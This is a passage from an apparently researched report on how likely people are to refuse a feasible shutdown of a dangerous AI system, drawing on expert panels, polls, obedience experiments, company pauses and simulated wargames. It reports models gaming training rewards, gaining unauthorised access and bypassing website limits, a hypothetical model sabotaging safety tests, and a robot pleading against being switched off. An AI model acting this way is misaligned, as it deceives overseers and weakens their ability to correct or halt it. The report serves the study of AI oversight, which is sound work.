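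Panel members need to know about both AI and cyberattacks. They receive advice on forecasting and do short calibration exercises. During the discussion, "superforecasters", people with exceptional records of prediction, question their reasoning. The same panel estimates every parameter because the answer for one parameter affects the answers for others. A single risk model can take each expert up to a month of part-time work, which is one reason SaferAI also experiments with using language models to simulate experts.

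The researchers had a reviewer check their twelve baseline probabilities, after secretly changing three of them and the reasons given for them. He objected to all three, which shows that he read carefully and had his own views. But one reviewer's agreement with the other nine is limited evidence that they were right.

Researchers studying refusal could borrow the mapping by replacing the test tasks with warnings of increasing strength. The weakest might be an alarm from one monitor, followed by a finding that the company's own staff have reproduced, then one that an outside laboratory has reproduced, and finally a death that investigators have traced to the model. The panel would estimate the probability of refusal at each level. Its estimates should normally fall as the warnings get stronger. An expert whose estimates rise has probably misread the question or has an explanation that the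 researchers should hear.

SaferAI's experience is also relevant to how finely to divide the question. Murray and colleagues find smaller steps easier to estimate, but experts who must follow one specified path may overlook others they would have allowed for in an overall judgement. A panel could estimate separately whether the safety team tells the board, whether the board votes for a halt and whether the engineers carry it out. Someone who has sat on boards might do better estimating the final outcome directly. Asking for both estimates would reveal any gap between them, which the panel could then try to explain.

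SaferAI has tested the method in depth only on cyberattacks. Murray and colleagues believe it would also work for loss of control, although they note that there is no equivalent baseline without AI.

Participants in a workshop of 22 specialists were more doubtful. In the workshop report, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) write that experts struggle to make informed judgements without data to calibrate on, and that loss of control has no historical analogues. Participants also doubted that more detailed models were worthwhile when there is so little evidence, since the detail can give a false sense of accuracy.

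Since nobody can check such estimates against outcomes, Jackson and colleagues suggest testing how much a result changes when its inputs change, and looking for conclusions that different models share. For example, two panels might put the refusal probability at 10% and 40% but agree that a government order would halve it. A government could act on that agreement without knowing which panel was closer to the truth.

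### The nearest questions so far

No one appears to have asked experts directly, in a published elicitation, how likely people are to refuse a feasible halt of an AI system. The closest large study is a three-round Delphi survey by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Between September and November 2025, they asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk, and 79% of the experts completed all three rounds.

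One of the risks was competitive dynamics, in which companies or countries race to develop AI and become more likely to release unsafe systems. Experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm that such a race might cause over the next five years. The worst level covered harms such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Experts gave this level an average probability of 16.6% if organisations and governments carried on as before, and about 7% if they made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI".

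Neither figure includes a judgement about refusal, because each scenario specifies how organisations and governments will behave. The gap between 16.6% and 7% indicates how much the experts think those efforts would help. To learn how likely the efforts are, Saeri and colleagues would have had to ask the experts which scenario they expected.

Broader questions are even harder to interpret. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers for the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 people who answered. Their answers cover every route to disaster, including deliberate misuse and systems that nobody could have stopped. The mean is more than three times the median, so the result depends heavily on how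 one combines the answers.

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, assumes that governments want to restrain AI development and asks whether they will still be able to. He examines what could take away that ability, such as the spread of computer hardware or the release of a catastrophically dangerous model, and argues that it may be impossible to recognise the point of no return. A panel could answer his question first and then estimate the probability of refusal for the cases in which a halt would still work.

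### A question a panel could answer

The committee question drawn from *AI 2027* didn't state what a halt would cost, and it left early restarts to a separate question. A fuller version, set in a company, covers both:

*In 2027, the board of a leading US AI company learns that a model it uses for research has been sabotaging safety tests. An outside laboratory has reproduced the finding. Engineers have shown that they can stop every copy within an hour, and this remains true for the next 14 days. Stopping the model would cost the company $1 billion and delay its next product by three months. A competitor is two months behind, and no government has ordered a halt. What is the probability that the company either fails to stop every copy within 14 days, or restarts one within the following 90 days before the outside laboratory has confirmed a repair?*

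Postponing the halt, stopping only some copies and restarting early all count as refusal, but a technical failure doesn't, because a premise of the question is that the off switch keeps working. The panel would predict what the company would do if such a crisis happened in 2027, not whether one will happen.

A discussion would probably still find gaps in the question. Someone might ask whether investigators may keep one copy running on an isolated computer. The organisers could add an exception for that copy, as long as it does no work for the company. The panel would then revise its answers, with everyone reading the question the same way.

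Compare a shorter version: *How likely are humans to fail to shut down a dangerous AI?* Suppose one expert thinks a halt would be infeasible in 30% of cases, and that people would refuse a feasible one 10% of the time. Another thinks a halt would be infeasible in 10% of cases and that people would refuse a feasible one 30% of the time. Both answer 37%:

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.37

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.37

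The first expert would spend money on better off-switches, and the second would change who has the power to order a halt. In a Delphi or IDEA study they would appear to agree, so the facilitator would have no reason to ask either to explain.

The same confusion may explain some of the public disagreement about loss of control. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) quotes the first International AI Safety Report's finding that some experts consider loss of control in the next several years implausible, while others consider it likely. Some of these experts may agree about machines but disagree about people, or the reverse.

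### Who is an expert on refusal

Staff at AI companies know what the systems do, how quickly they can be stopped and what executives worry about. A safety researcher may know, for example, that a warning last year led to three weeks of meetings, which no outsider could discover. But employees' estimates may be biased, because they would be predicting how their colleagues, and often they themselves, would behave, and they may own shares in the company. Former employees have fewer ties to the company, though some left over disputes about safety.

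Officials know how governments issue orders, which lawyers have to approve them and how often a minister overrules an agency. But they may know little about AI, and a recent case can be hard to learn from, even for them. According to Perez, the US government has not published its June 2026 order to Anthropic or stated the legal basis for it.

Unlike the others, forecasters have a record of checked predictions. The forecasting tournament that supplied two of Hanea and colleagues' datasets included many questions about decisions, such as whether Turkey would release the imprisoned Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan by a certain date. Participants in the workshop on risk modelling doubted that general forecasters know enough to answer highly technical questions about AI. That objection is weaker for refusal, because the model question includes the technical facts, so forecasters only have to predict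 what a board will do. But most tournament questions resolved within about a year, and forecasters have had little practice with decisions this rare.

A good panel would probably need all three groups. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) similarly recommends that panels on biological weapons include people who understand attackers and defenders as well as people who can interpret AI tests. For refusal, it would make sense to add people who have ordered or resisted expensive shutdowns in other industries, such as a manager who has shut down a chemical plant or a regulator who has grounded an aircraft. Even if they have never worked with AI, they have seen how people behave when a warning is uncertain and stopping is expensive.

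Seniority is a poor guide to accuracy. When experts answered questions about the Great Barrier Reef, neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise meaningfully predicted how accurate they were. The most accurate and best-calibrated participants were not among those their colleagues had recommended. Good data existed on the topics covered, starfish and sea temperature, so experience might matter more for questions about AI refusing shutdown. But organisers should still be wary of building a panel from the best-known names.

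The panel does not have to be large. Hemming and colleagues found that combining the estimates of all 58 people who stayed for the second round gave no better results than an average group of five to nine. They recommend recruiting ten to twelve, because about a quarter of their participants dropped out.

### Common errors and how to reduce them

People tend to be overconfident and give intervals that are too narrow. In the reef study, men's 80% intervals typically contained the truth 61% of the time. Women gave wider intervals, which typically contained it 81% of the time. The usual remedies are the four-step question and practice with questions whose answers are known, but these are harder to apply to refusal. An expert who says "between 10% and 40%" about a single board can't be shown to be right or wrong, because the board will either refuse or not. Hanea and colleagues note that many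 researchers ask for such limits mainly to make people think harder about their best guess. The limits are still useful for that, because an expert who has to explain how refusal could be 40% likely may notice a reason she had missed.

**Anchoring** is the tendency to stay too close to the first number one sees or thinks of. A panellist who has just read that no team in Intelligence Rising ever took the final chance to delay may start near 100% and adjust too little. The standard remedy is to collect private estimates before panellists see each other's. Hemming and colleagues also left out past data unless it was public and participants needed it to understand the question, while SaferAI gives its experts as much background as possible. An organiser could do both by asking for one estimate without the wargame results and another after the panel has read them. Participants in the reef study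 still anchored on their own first answers. They typically changed only three of their 13 best guesses, although two thirds of the changes moved the guess closer to the truth.

**Shared sources.** Ten experts who have all read *AI 2027* may make the same mistake, which averaging can't remove. The design effect that makes players in the same room less informative applies here too. If the correlation between experts' errors is 0.3, ten experts provide about as much information as 2.7 independent ones, and 272 experts only about as much as 3.3. This may be one reason the group of 58 did no better than the small groups. The obvious remedy is to recruit people who get their information in different ways, and to ask everyone to list the evidence behind their first estimate. Giving more weight to people who list more reasons may not help. When Hanea and colleagues did this, accuracy was worse than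 under most of the other weighting rules.

People who agree to spend a month thinking about AI disasters are probably more worried than those who decline. Audience members at a public event on AI risk at Harvard University gave an average probability of 50.5% for extinction or severe disempowerment, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. The event's organisers worded the question slightly differently and asked it more than two years later, but self-selection probably explains much of the gap. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the risk of self-selection bias in their Delphi study, in which 20% of direct invitees completed the survey and other participants had nominated themselves.

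A panel of experts worried about AI could overestimate or underestimate the probability of refusal. Some worried experts think companies are reckless and would give a high figure. Others work on safety at those companies, trust their colleagues to act, and would give a lower one. An optimist who considers most warnings false alarms might also give a high figure, expecting boards to ignore the warnings and thinking they would be right to. Before the first round, organisers could ask everyone how dangerous they think AI is and how often such warnings are true, then report the refusal estimates separately for people with different views. This would not make the panel representative, but it would show whether inviting different people could have changed the answer.

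## What people say they would do and what they do

Experts on a panel predict what a board or cabinet would decide. Researchers can also ask people what they would do themselves, or find out what people did when they faced a similar decision. What people say they would do often differs from what they do, sometimes by a very large margin and not always in the same direction.

### Polls on pausing AI

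A survey about halting an AI system can include at least three kinds of question. Respondents give an opinion when they answer "Should someone stop it?", predict their own behaviour when they answer "Would you stop it?", and predict a group's behaviour when they answer "Would your organisation stop it?" A director who would vote for a shutdown but expects to lose the vote would answer yes, yes and no. Only her last answer reflects how likely she thinks her board is to refuse.

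Recent polls of Americans mostly measure opinions. The table gives results from Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), Just Capital (2026) and a Data for Progress poll that Common Dreams reported.

| Poll | Sample | Proposal | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, July–August 2025 | 1,509 adults | Temporarily pause development of AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place | 67% |
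| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Ban more powerful systems temporarily, or have no rules | 63% for the ban |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The same voters | Ban more powerful systems, or set mandatory safety standards | 21% for the ban |
| Just Capital, August 2026 | US adults | Pause or slow AI development so that each release can be evaluated more carefully | 72% |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | More than 1,300 likely voters | Pause advanced AI development and permanently prohibit superintelligence | 68% |

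Support for a ban fell from 63% to 21% when the AI Policy Institute offered voters safety standards, rather than no rules, as the alternative. Real boards nearly always have a middle option, such as the extra monitoring that the chief executive proposes in *AI 2027*. A survey that offers only "stop" and "carry on" will therefore make people look more willing to halt a system than they are.

The proposals also include a reason to pause but none of the downsides. When Just Capital asked about downsides separately, 33% of Americans said that more competition from Chinese models would be a major problem if development paused, and 40% said the same about the United States losing technological or military dominance. Some of the support is also mild. Among people who use AI a few times a week, 29% strongly supported a pause and 49% somewhat supported one. A minister deciding whether to switch off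 a system that hospitals use could not count on all of these people to keep supporting her once the hospitals complained.

In a survey by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, 64% of adults wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until the technology is proven safe, but around half expected companies to develop it quickly with minimal safeguards. Many people who want a pause therefore don't expect one. The second figure isn't an estimate of refusal, though, because people may think that nobody has the power to impose a pause.

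The people who would have to decide are harder to reach. The Institute for Security and Technology surveyed 111 US national security practitioners between April 30 and July 15, 2026, including former under secretaries, retired generals and serving officials. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, 2026) says the survey was meant to learn how such people think about timelines, thresholds and the probability of losing control. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports that over half put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at or above the level they consider acceptable. An official who finds the risk unacceptable might shut down a suspicious model, or might fund better defences and leave it running. Researchers could find out with only one or two more questions, for instance by describing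 a warning to each respondent and asking what they would recommend and what they think the president would do.

### What company staff have signed

Staff at AI companies have expressed their views mainly through a petition, "Pacing the Frontier". In July 2026, its signatories asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories include senior executives.

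The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, counts 1,224 signatures on the letter, but nobody has counted the employees who read it and decided not to sign, so the signatories can't be treated as a survey sample. OpenAI and Anthropic have both endorsed the letter, so signing probably carries little risk for their staff. The signatories also ask for the means to slow down without committing anyone to use them. In Barnett and Scher's terms, they want an Off Switch, but they could still disagree about every proposed Halt.

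Company leaders have come closer to saying what their own organisations would do. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that they increasingly agree that AI may soon have to slow down, but that no single company can risk doing so alone. In a June 2026 post quoted by Dawn, Anthropic wrote that a pause by one lab "is achievable immediately, but accomplishes much less" than a joint one.

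Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September because he did not want to contribute to a race with OpenAI. Giving up a job is stronger evidence of sincerity than signing a letter. But each resignation also leaves the company with one fewer person who might argue for a halt, so many resignations could raise the probability of refusal.

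### Why answers differ from actions

**Social desirability bias** is the tendency to give answers that make one look good. Few executives would tell an interviewer that they would keep a dangerous model running to protect their bonus, so asking them directly will probably make refusal look rarer than it would be.

Survey researchers sometimes get around this with a list experiment. They show half the respondents four harmless statements and ask only how many are true of them. The other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I would keep a suspicious model running if stopping it meant losing our largest customer." If the first half report an average of 1.9 true statements and the second half 2.2, about 30% of people agree with the sensitive statement, although no individual has admitted it. The method needs many respondents. With 500 in each half and a typical spread of answers,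 the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points. The method might work for the staff of a large company, but there are too few directors to use it on a board. An interviewer could instead ask each director how many of her colleagues would vote against a shutdown, which is easier to answer honestly.

**Hypothetical bias** is the gap between what people say or do when nothing is at stake and what they do when the stakes are real. Even honest people can show it, because they may not know how they will behave. Behavioural experiments show how large the gap can be, and a few of them involve switching something off.

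### Switching off a robot that objects

In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) gave 85 people, nearly all of them students, the chance to switch off a small humanoid robot called Nao. Each person first spent about ten minutes with the robot, planning a week's activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. The researchers told participants that the session was a test of a new algorithm, but an experimenter in another room was choosing the robot's responses from a script.

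The experimenter then told each person over a loudspeaker that saving the data might take a while and that they could switch the robot off if they liked. The robot begged about half of them, chosen at random, not to switch it off and said it was scared. Of the 43 people who heard this, 13 left the robot on, but only one of the other 42 did. People who switched off the objecting robot hesitated for 10.0 seconds on average, compared with 4.7 seconds for those whose robot stayed silent.

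The study also varied the robot's friendliness, so that it joked and talked about itself in half the sessions and kept to the task in the other half. Friendliness made no significant difference to whether people switched it off. People hesitated longest, 14.4 seconds on average, when a robot that had been businesslike suddenly pleaded. The researchers suggest that the plea clashed with the impression people had already formed. Training models to sound impersonal may therefore not protect a company's staff from an emotional appeal.

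Horstmann and colleagues also had a sensible way to separate inability from refusal, a problem that comes up in AI cases. Many participants had trouble with the button, and eleven needed help from the experimenter. The researchers counted anyone who tried to switch the robot off as having decided to do so.

Nobody had ordered the participants to switch off the objecting robot, and leaving it on for a few minutes would harm no one, so the share who left it on, 30%, is not an estimate of how often people would refuse to shut down an AI system. Some left it on because they felt sorry for it or did not want to act against its will, others because they were curious about what it would do next or afraid of breaking it. With a sample of 43 people, the true rate for similar students could be from about 19% to 45%.

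Horstmann and colleagues describe an earlier study that gave participants an instruction instead of a choice. Every participant smashed a small robot with a hammer when told to, though that robot was much less lifelike than Nao. An engineer explicitly ordered to stop a model may be just as obedient, however much the model protests. The plea is more likely to matter to someone with discretion, and board members and ministers have the most. But they would usually read about the model in a report instead of sitting in a room with it, and a capable model would probably give them reasons to keep it running instead of telling them it was frightened. An experiment on boards should test both kinds of objection.

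### What observers expected of Milgram's participants

In the early 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram told participants at Yale University to give another man an electric shock each time he got a question wrong. The shocks appeared to rise in steps to 450 volts. The man was working for Milgram and received no shocks, but he seemed to be in pain. When participants hesitated, the experimenter told them to go on.

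Milgram described the procedure to about 40 psychiatrists and asked how far participants would go. They predicted that roughly one in a thousand would reach the 450-volt maximum. In the first version he published, 26 of 40 participants (65%) did. He also asked 110 people what they would do themselves, and all of them expected to stop before the maximum. Some participants later said they had doubted that the shocks were real, so the rate may be lower among people who are fully convinced, but even a quarter of 65% would be far above the psychiatrists' prediction.

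Like a panel on AI refusal, the psychiatrists were predicting a decision they had never watched anyone make. They were probably wrong partly because they thought about what sort of person would hurt a stranger and too little about the situation, in which an experimenter kept insisting and each step was small, with no obvious place to stop. Experts who picture a responsible director reading a frightening report might make the same mistake. They should also picture the board spending the previous month extending monitoring one week at a time.

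Obedience could make refusal either more or less likely. If the chief executive orders a shutdown, Milgram's results suggest that most engineers would carry it out, including those who think it is a mistake. If she wants the model to keep running, engineers who think it is dangerous may keep it running. Much then depends on what the person in charge wants, but Milgram's experiment offers little evidence about that because his participants were taking orders, whereas a cabinet deciding on a shutdown usually has nobody above it.

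Horstmann and colleagues report that in a version of the experiment with a robot victim, every participant gave the maximum shock, compared with 40% in the corresponding version with a human victim. This result makes it less likely that sympathy for a machine would stop an employee from obeying an order to shut it down.

### The same choice with imaginary and real mice

*Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) compared a hypothetical decision with a real one. One group of participants stood in front of two cages, one with five mice and one with a single mouse. A machine would shock the five mice after 20 seconds unless the participant pressed a button that sent the shock to the single mouse. No mouse received a shock, but participants did not know that. Another group only read a description and said what they would do.

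Of the people who only read about the choice, 34% said they would not press the button, but only 16% of the people facing real mice did not press it. Participants also answered a set of standard moral dilemmas on paper, and their answers did not predict who would press the button.

Pressing the button resembles ordering a halt, because both cause a smaller harm to prevent a larger one. The hypothetical question made people look about twice as unwilling to intervene as they were. Milgram's respondents erred in the opposite direction, predicting that they would behave much better than participants did. Because the bias can go either way, we can't treat a survey result as an upper or lower limit. If 30% of directors say they would refuse a shutdown, the share who would actually refuse could be higher or lower.

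The mouse experiment leaves out the factors that probably matter most to a board. Intervening harmed the single mouse but not the participant, the warning was not in doubt, and the participant had no colleagues to persuade.

For a closer comparison, researchers could have participants work with an AI assistant that earns them real money, then tell them that it may be corrupting a charity's records. Participants could switch it off, but they would lose the rest of their earnings. A second group would read about the same situation and say what they would do. If 10% of the readers said they would leave the assistant on and 25% of the workers actually did, having money at stake would have tripled the odds of refusal. The result would apply only to small sums and individual decisions, but it would measure hypothetical bias for a shutdown instead of inferring it from an experiment with mice.

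### What AI companies have stopped

AI companies have stopped or withdrawn several things since 2025. Most of the Anthropic cases below come from Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

| Date | What stopped | Main cost | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Access to GPT-4o in ChatGPT | Angry users | OpenAI |
| February 2026 | A training run for Claude Mythos Preview, which went back to an earlier version | Three days of training | Anthropic |
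| April 2026 | Changes to the environments used in training | About a month of changes | Anthropic |
| June 2026 | All customer access to two Claude models | Lost business, amount unpublished | Anthropic, under a US government order |
| Summer 2026 | Cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and some of their higher-risk training | Several weeks' delay to that training | Anthropic |
| October 2026 | Live internet access during internal evaluations | Less realistic tests | Anthropic |

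OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5. Many users who had grown attached to the older model's warmer manner protested, and within about a day CEO Sam Altman promised to restore it for paying subscribers. OpenAI removed it again in February 2026, when, by the company's count, only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

The return of GPT-4o shows that a company will quickly reverse a withdrawal when customers object. It wasn't a refusal, because OpenAI had withdrawn the model to replace it with a newer one, not in response to a warning. If OpenAI had withdrawn it on safety grounds, the same customers would presumably have protested, and the company would have had to weigh their anger against the warning. The second withdrawal went more smoothly, perhaps because so few people still used the model. A regulator who wants a halt to last might therefore help users move to another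 system first.

Anthropic did halt work in response to warnings. In February its staff noticed that the model in training was finding ways to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. They discarded three days of training and changed the environments, the simulated tasks a model learns from. During the freeze in April they found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use, and reinstated those only after fixing them. The summer pauses followed incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. By August 31, Anthropic had restarted those tests and most of the training with new safeguards, but kept some high-risk environments off.

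In October, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around restrictions on websites, both in tests and in internal use, and it cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). *Anthropic Halts Internet Access Amid AI Model Issues* (Newsradio 95 WXTK, 2026) adds that some of the sites were government sites and that the company promised better monitoring and more frequent reports. To judge whether the August restart came too early, we would need to know which of these incidents happened after it.

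In each of these cases, the company stopped an activity and kept its business going. Claude kept running without web access, and three days of training is a small loss for a company that trains models for months. The June withdrawal was a bigger loss, but it took a government order, which according to NTD's *Anthropic Abruptly Disables 2 Claude Models After US Bans Use* covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both paused some training and releases, but neither is stopping. These cases are fairly good evidence that a company will order a temporary halt that does little harm to its business after an embarrassing incident. They are much weaker evidence about whether a company would order a halt that would make it lose its lead.

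### A promise to pause

Anthropic also once made a written promise about more expensive halts. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 set out levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that drops this commitment. The company made the change on its own authority, and the change had no direct financial cost because nothing stopped or restarted that day.

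Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. It had found the capability levels much more ambiguous than it expected. For example, its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't easily show that the risk is low, but passing those tests isn't enough to show that the risk is high. Governments had also moved slowly, putting competitiveness ahead of safety. And one company alone might be unable to provide some of the safeguards for more capable models, such as protection against theft by the most capable states.

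An executive put the competitive argument more bluntly, telling *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. The company now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and much of what it once promised unconditionally depends on what others do.

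Many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some have concluded that AI companies' safety commitments are worthless. Many now expect Anthropic to make some effort, but not enough to interfere much with its business. They also ask why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic could not keep.

The company's earlier conduct counts against the most cynical version of this view. In May 2025 it introduced stronger safeguards against biological and chemical weapons, although it was unsure whether its models had reached the level that required them. It said the burden of keeping this promise was reasonable, but it withdrew the part of the promise about pausing before that part became difficult to keep.

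Anthropic's decision to drop the promise is useful evidence about stated intentions, although it was not itself a refusal, because no warning had arrived that clearly required a pause. A forecaster who read the policy in 2024 could reasonably have given Anthropic a low probability of refusal, and would have had to revise it two years later even though no crisis had occurred. A lab that sincerely tells a survey "we would stop" may later abandon that commitment. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training". An implicit promise that its maker can rewrite should lower an estimate of refusal by less than a law or a contract would.

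### The decision to keep the 737 MAX flying

One case from aviation involved a formal warning, a clear decision-maker and an expensive halt. On October 29, 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed in Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Software called MCAS had been pushing the aircraft's nose down. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), sent airlines a directive about the problem on November 7.

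The FAA also estimated the remaining risk, and FlightGlobal reports that the analysis predicted 15 fatal accidents over the aircraft's service life if nobody changed the system. The analysis was dated December 3, according to Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019). The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. On March 10, 2019, a second 737 MAX crashed, this time in Ethiopia, and killed 157 people. After another risk assessment, the FAA grounded the aircraft, which shows that it could have done so in December.

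Fifteen crashes sounds like an overwhelming reason to ground an aircraft, but the FAA was deciding about the next few months. Koenig, in *FAA analysis predicted many more Boeing Max 737 crashes without a fix*, writes that the estimate covered the next few decades. If that means 30 years, the average is one crash every two years. The chance of at least one crash in the 97 days between the analysis and the Ethiopian accident would then be

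1 − e^(−0.5 × 97/365) ≈ 12%

The true figure under the FAA's assumptions was lower, because airlines had only recently begun receiving the aircraft and flew few of them. Boeing was also promising a quick repair. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) quotes a Boeing official who told pilots in late November that it might take about six weeks. With a small risk and a repair expected soon, waiting could look like good management. The repair was still unfinished when the committee published its report 22 months later.

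AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reports that the FAA's estimate also assumed 99 out of 100 crews would respond correctly within ten seconds, despite a confusing mass of alarms. If one crew in ten had failed, the same method would have predicted about 150 crashes. Boeing had reason to think the assumption was too generous, because one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012. The company could find no record of having told the FAA. The FAA therefore acted on a weaker warning than the available evidence supported. A government that relies on an AI company's own tests could end up in the same position.

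FAA officials did not think they had refused anything, and the agency said it had used the analysis to confirm that its directive to pilots was the right response. Its safety chief, Ali Bahrami, later told the committee's staff that what the FAA had learned about MCAS after the first crash did not seriously concern him, because the design relied on pilots to intervene. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the committee, said the FAA had "rolled the dice" with passengers' safety. By the definition used for AI, the decision was a refusal by postponement, because a halt was feasible and would have prevented the second crash. Whether it was unreasonable at the time depends on how much the FAA should have distrusted its own figure. An independent review of the FAA's method, described in The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*, found that the method's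 very precise numbers rested on subjective judgements.

The FAA had more advantages than most AI regulators would. It employed specialists, had clear legal power to ground aircraft and had a recent crash to learn from. An AI regulator without them might be slower to act, but a single case isn't enough to estimate how much slower, or how often the FAA itself makes the same choice.

### Why the cases don't give a rate

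It is tempting to put these cases in a list, count the refusals and divide. The result would mostly measure which decisions become public.

Suppose companies receive 100 serious warnings, halt in response to 20 and carry on after the other 80. They announce 15 of the halts, because halting makes them look responsible. Four of the refusals end in accidents that investigators write about, and nobody outside the companies hears about the other 76. The public record then contains 15 halts and four refusals, a refusal rate of 21%, when the true rate is 80%. Someone who studied only accidents would instead overestimate the rate, because a successful halt leaves no accident to study. The 737 MAX is famous because the second aircraft crashed, and few people would have heard of the December analysis if Boeing had finished its repair in six weeks.

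Small refusals are especially hard to find. Anthropic disclosed that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed an automated monitor's alarms as false positives, which left flawed environments in training longer than they should have been. Each dismissal was a decision by someone who had been warned and could have acted. These dismissals are known only because Anthropic investigated and published its findings, which didn't include how many there were.

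Most of the recorded halts also caused only small losses. If refusal becomes more likely as the losses grow, a refusal rate calculated from three-day rollbacks and suspended web access will be too low for a shutdown that costs billions. We could correct for this if the record contained halts and refusals with many different levels of loss, but it has almost none with large losses.

Hindsight also affects what counts as a warning. After an accident, investigators search old emails and find the engineer who predicted it, but they rarely look for engineers who predicted accidents that never happened. A coder who knows the outcome will tend to classify an ambiguous memo as a clear warning, and the decision to carry on as a refusal. Coders could reduce this bias by working from documents with the outcome removed, though most would still recognise the case from a memo about MCAS.

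A better record would start before anyone knows the outcome. Each time a monitor or an employee raises an alarm above an agreed level, the company would log the evidence, the estimated chance that the alarm was true, who could have ordered a halt, what halting would have cost and what that person decided. An auditor could add later whether the alarm was true. The denominator would then include false alarms and quiet decisions to carry on. Anthropic's new policy sets a public goal of keeping central records of all its critical AI development activities, which could include this log. But employees who expect outsiders to read the log may raise fewer alarms or describe them more mildly, so the auditor should also compare it with the monitors' output.

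## Language models as substitute players and experts

A company would need years to fill a log of alarms, and few organisers could recruit enough people for the wargame with 160 groups. Language models can play the same game cheaply and as often as the organisers like. League and Dawson write that simulated play allows hundreds of runs in hours, while human players manage dozens over months. Running each of the experiment's eight combinations 500 times instead of 20 would shrink the margin of error for a refusal rate of 30% from about 20 percentage points to four.

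Organisers can also change one condition at a time, such as moving the rival from two months behind to six, without altering another word of the scenario. This is impossible with people because each new group has different players. But the smaller margin of error applies only to the model's behaviour.

### How a simulated game works

*Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) describes Snow Globe, one of the first systems for simulating games in which players can do anything they can put into words. One language model acts as moderator and presents the situation. Other models act as players, each with a "persona", a short description such as "lawyer" or "data scientist". The program sends each player its persona, a record of the game so far and the question "What action or actions do you take in response?" If several players form a team, one of them merges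 their answers.

The moderator then combines the plans into a story of what happens next. Its instructions include the sentence "Include unexpected consequences", so that some events occur that no player ordered. After the game, it answers questions about the record, which in a shutdown game could include whether the board stopped every copy within 14 days. Runs differ because the models' output is partly random, and the answers from all the runs would give a refusal rate.

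Hogan and Brennen used language models to simulate an exercise about an AI incident in under a minute, compared with twenty minutes or more for a small group of people. They also ran a game in which the leaders of two invented countries both want the same province. Armed conflict broke out in 1 of 20 runs when both leaders were instructed to avoid war at all costs, in 4 of 20 when one of them would instead start a war if necessary, and in 14 of 20 when both would.

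They warn against relying heavily on these probabilities, but they take the pattern as a sign that personalities affect outcomes. The model may only have been following instructions, since the warlike leaders' instructions mentioned starting a war. An organiser who tells a simulated chief executive to protect the company's lead no matter what should expect many refusals for the same reason.

### Models and human experts in the same game

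The best comparison between language models and people is *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 214 national security experts, who formed 48 teams and advised the US president in a fictional crisis near the Taiwan Strait. In the first move, teams recommended a response and set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The organisers randomly varied the weapon's accuracy and how well its crew had trained. By the second move, the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and China either tried to escalate the crisis or wanted to keep the status quo.

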